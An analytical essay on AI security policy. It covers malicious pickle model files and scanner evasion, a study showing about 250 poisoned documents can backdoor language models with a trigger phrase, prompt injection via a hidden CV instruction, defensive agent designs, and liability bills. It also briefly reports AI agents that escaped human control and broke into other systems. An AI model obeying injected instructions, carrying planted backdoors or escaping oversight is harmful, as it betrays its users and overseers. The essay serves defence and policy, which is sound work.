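Many AI model files are closer to small programs than to lists of numbers. Python, the main programming language for AI, includes a format called pickle that can save almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the computer carries them out when someone opens the file. The instructions can call almost any Python function, so an attacker can add a call that steals passwords or takes control of the machine. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found such files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Warnings about the format go back to 2011.

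Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the values of the weights, so it contains no code to run. Once the publisher chooses this format, nobody who downloads the model has to inspect it for hidden code, much as a developer's choice of a memory-safe language protects everyone who uses the software from many memory bugs.

Adoption of safer file formats has been slow, as it was with memory-safe languages. In March 2025, about 45 percent of the popular model collections on Hugging Face still contained pickle files, and 21 percent contained only pickle files. Publishers who convert a model to a safer format often keep the old file available as well.

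Users of the old pickle files have weaker defences. Scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. In 219 of the 1,426 pickle-only collections that Kellas and colleagues checked, the loader failed to open at least one model, and some library maintainers switch it off for that reason.

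PickleBall works out which functions a harmless model needs by analysing the library that made it. In its developers' test on 336 models, it blocked all 84 malicious ones but failed to load about 20 percent of the harmless ones. Changing the format is therefore the better solution where the publisher is willing.

Safetensors protects the computer from the file, but the weights inside can still contain a backdoor. A digital signature shows who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

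### How much poison does an attacker need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was fairly harmless. The model was supposed to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

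The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, while 100 were not enough. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

In the study, 250 documents were enough to attack the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1 percent, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the study's average length.

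The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study's models were small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives later safety training. In a related experiment, a backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Anthropic adds that more harmful behaviour has proved harder to plant than gibberish, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

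Filtering is the obvious defence, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a memory-safe language. A working bounds check on a 16-byte buffer blocks every attempt to write a seventeenth byte. If a filter catches 99 of every 100 poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. That may be too much work, but an attacker with enough time or money can still succeed.

### Government guidance on data

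In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on protecting AI data. One of their recommendations comes close to removing a class of flaws in large datasets. Some of these datasets are only lists of web links, and the linked pages can change owners after someone has compiled the list. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an attacker can often spend about $1,000 to gain control of enough of such a dataset to poison it.

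The agencies recommend that the dataset's curator publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who downloads the item can recalculate the hash and discard the item if it doesn't match the published one. The curator calculates and publishes the hashes once, and downloaders can automate the check.

A hash cannot show that an item was clean to begin with. It also doesn't help with text that a developer's software collects straight from the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. For such data, the agencies suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many different sites, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

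The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI. The agencies tell them to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, and to avoid web-crawled data if they cannot check it properly. They also ask but do not require the developers of large models to filter their data and, ideally, to provide evidence that the filters work. That last request fits Coker's argument best, because a clinic that buys a chatbot cannot inspect the billions of words it was trained on.

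### Why models obey hidden instructions

Prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model reads, is a harder problem. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and if one applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

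He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A carelessly written website pastes the attacker's text into its own command, and the database runs the result. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, partly because of better defaults. Its decline is therefore a second success for security by design in conventional software, alongside memory safety.

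A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to give priority to the recruiter or by putting labels around the CV. But the labels are also text, and the model has only learned to follow them, so an attack can still succeed. David C thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He advises them to assume that a model can be fooled and to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do.

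### Designing around a model that can be fooled

In the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich took this approach, leaving the model as it was and changing the system around it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the general method, which they call "code-then-execute", in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

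1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program. The program reads the calendar, passes the entries to a second model for formatting and emails the result to the boss's address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. The second model reads the calendar, which may contain text from strangers. It has no access to email, files or any other tool, so all it can do is return text.
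4. The software puts that text into the email and sends it to the address already written in the program.

A malicious calendar entry cannot add a recipient or open another file, because the program was complete before any model processed the entry. It can still change what the email says, and the attack succeeds if the boss acts on a false schedule.

The same researchers describe simpler designs, with different trade-offs.

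| Design | What the system does | What hidden text can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Any task that is not on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Alter the content passed to those actions | A plan that adapts to what the model reads |
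| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Answers that do not fit the format |

All of these designs make an assistant less useful. A user could not say "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because the right actions depend on an email that the planning model must not read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should build agents for narrower tasks. The designs in the table also assume that the user is honest and has not pasted in an attacker's text.

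More recently, researchers have tried to recover some of the lost usefulness. *SPA* (2026) extends the method to assistants that work across several requests, where a later task may reuse earlier results.

These designs meet part of Coker's standard, because the maker does the work and the customer is protected by default. But the protection covers the assistant's actions, not its conclusions or the text it writes. How much that matters depends on the job. An assistant that files invoices can work under tight restrictions, while one that summarises the news for a minister could do harm just by writing a misleading summary.

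### Who should carry the burden?

Coker argues that the most capable organisation should carry more of the burden, but with AI it is often unclear which organisation that is. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A start-up fine-tunes it and sells it as an appointments assistant, and a clinic connects the assistant to its email. A stranger sends the clinic an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with patient records.

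The start-up was in the best position to prevent this. It built a product that could read emails from strangers and send out records in the same task, and one of the designs above would have separated those abilities. The publisher could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions more often, but it didn't know about the clinic. If the leak had come from a backdoor in the original training data, only the publisher could have checked that data. The party best able to prevent a leak therefore depends on the flaw, and a law that always blamed the same party would often blame the wrong one.

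A sensible liability rule would give each party different duties. The publisher would have to use a safe file format and show how it filtered its data. The start-up would have to restrict the assistant's tools and test it against hidden instructions. The clinic could be at fault for switching off those restrictions, but hardly for failing to examine the weights.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has drafted template bills for US states. One of them (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the developer of a frontier model, one of the most advanced, as a product manufacturer unless someone else had "substantially altered" the model. The bill would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

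Who is responsible depends largely on what counts as a substantial alteration. If the start-up's fine-tuning counts, the start-up could become responsible for a backdoor it had no means of finding. If it does not, the publisher might be held responsible for what the start-up taught the model.

In a summary of another bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. It says that developers hold the evidence inside their labs and use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. Such contracts move the burden away from the more capable party, so the institute's argument here is close to Coker's general one. But a publisher of free model weights cannot recall the copies or supervise their use. Strict liability might lead it to stop publishing, and the clinic's start-up would then have to buy access from a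 larger company.

### What the US government has done since

Sean Cairncross, Coker's successor, has talked about secure AI more directly than Coker did. In February 2026 he said his office was preparing an AI security policy framework. He said the internet's builders had left security out at the start and people had been "reverse engineering" ever since. He wanted to avoid that with AI (Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*). In March he promised that new AI technologies would be secure by design, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He presented security as a way to deploy American AI faster and compete with China, rather than as an obligation for developers.

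On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

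Most of these measures protect other people's systems from capable models. That is worthwhile, and faster patching helps everyone who runs old software. But the order does not call for developers to use safe file formats, check their training data or separate an assistant's tools from untrusted text. A clearinghouse for patches also supports finding and fixing flaws, which secure by design was supposed to make less necessary.

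### Voluntary cooperation or legal duties?

Cairncross argued for voluntary cooperation at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, saying that a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. He wanted a flexible network in which companies and the government share information and respond quickly to incidents, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). A month later he said that AI's skill at coding and finding flaws had exposed problems that organisations had neglected for decades, rather than creating new ones (CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

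The speed argument is strong for prompt injection, because researchers are still improving the defences and a detailed rule could lock in a poor defence. It is weak for model files, because the danger of the pickle format has been public for 15 years and the safe alternative has existed for four. A rule that published models must not be able to run code when they load would still be sound today. And if AI mostly exposes old problems, as Cairncross says, lawmakers have had decades to learn which fixes work.

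Supporters of legal duties argue that companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements at any time. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They were responding mainly to AI agents that had escaped human control and broken into other systems that summer. Security by design addresses only part of that problem, because such agents can cause harm without any outside attacker.

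Senators were already discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the news site Transformer reported in December. None of these proposals is law.

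The SAFE AI Act's approach would work better for some security failures than others. If hidden text made an agent attack a stranger's computer, the developer might have to pay, even though the company that deployed the agent had chosen its tools. That would give the developer a reason to sell agents with safe limits already in place. The approach would protect the clinic's patients less if the start-up had removed those limits.

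Other bills would protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. VentureBeat reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would also limit liability in return for disclosure. Publishing a document is much easier than following recognised security standards, as the 2023 strategy's safe harbour required, and a developer could do it while still distributing its models as pickle files.
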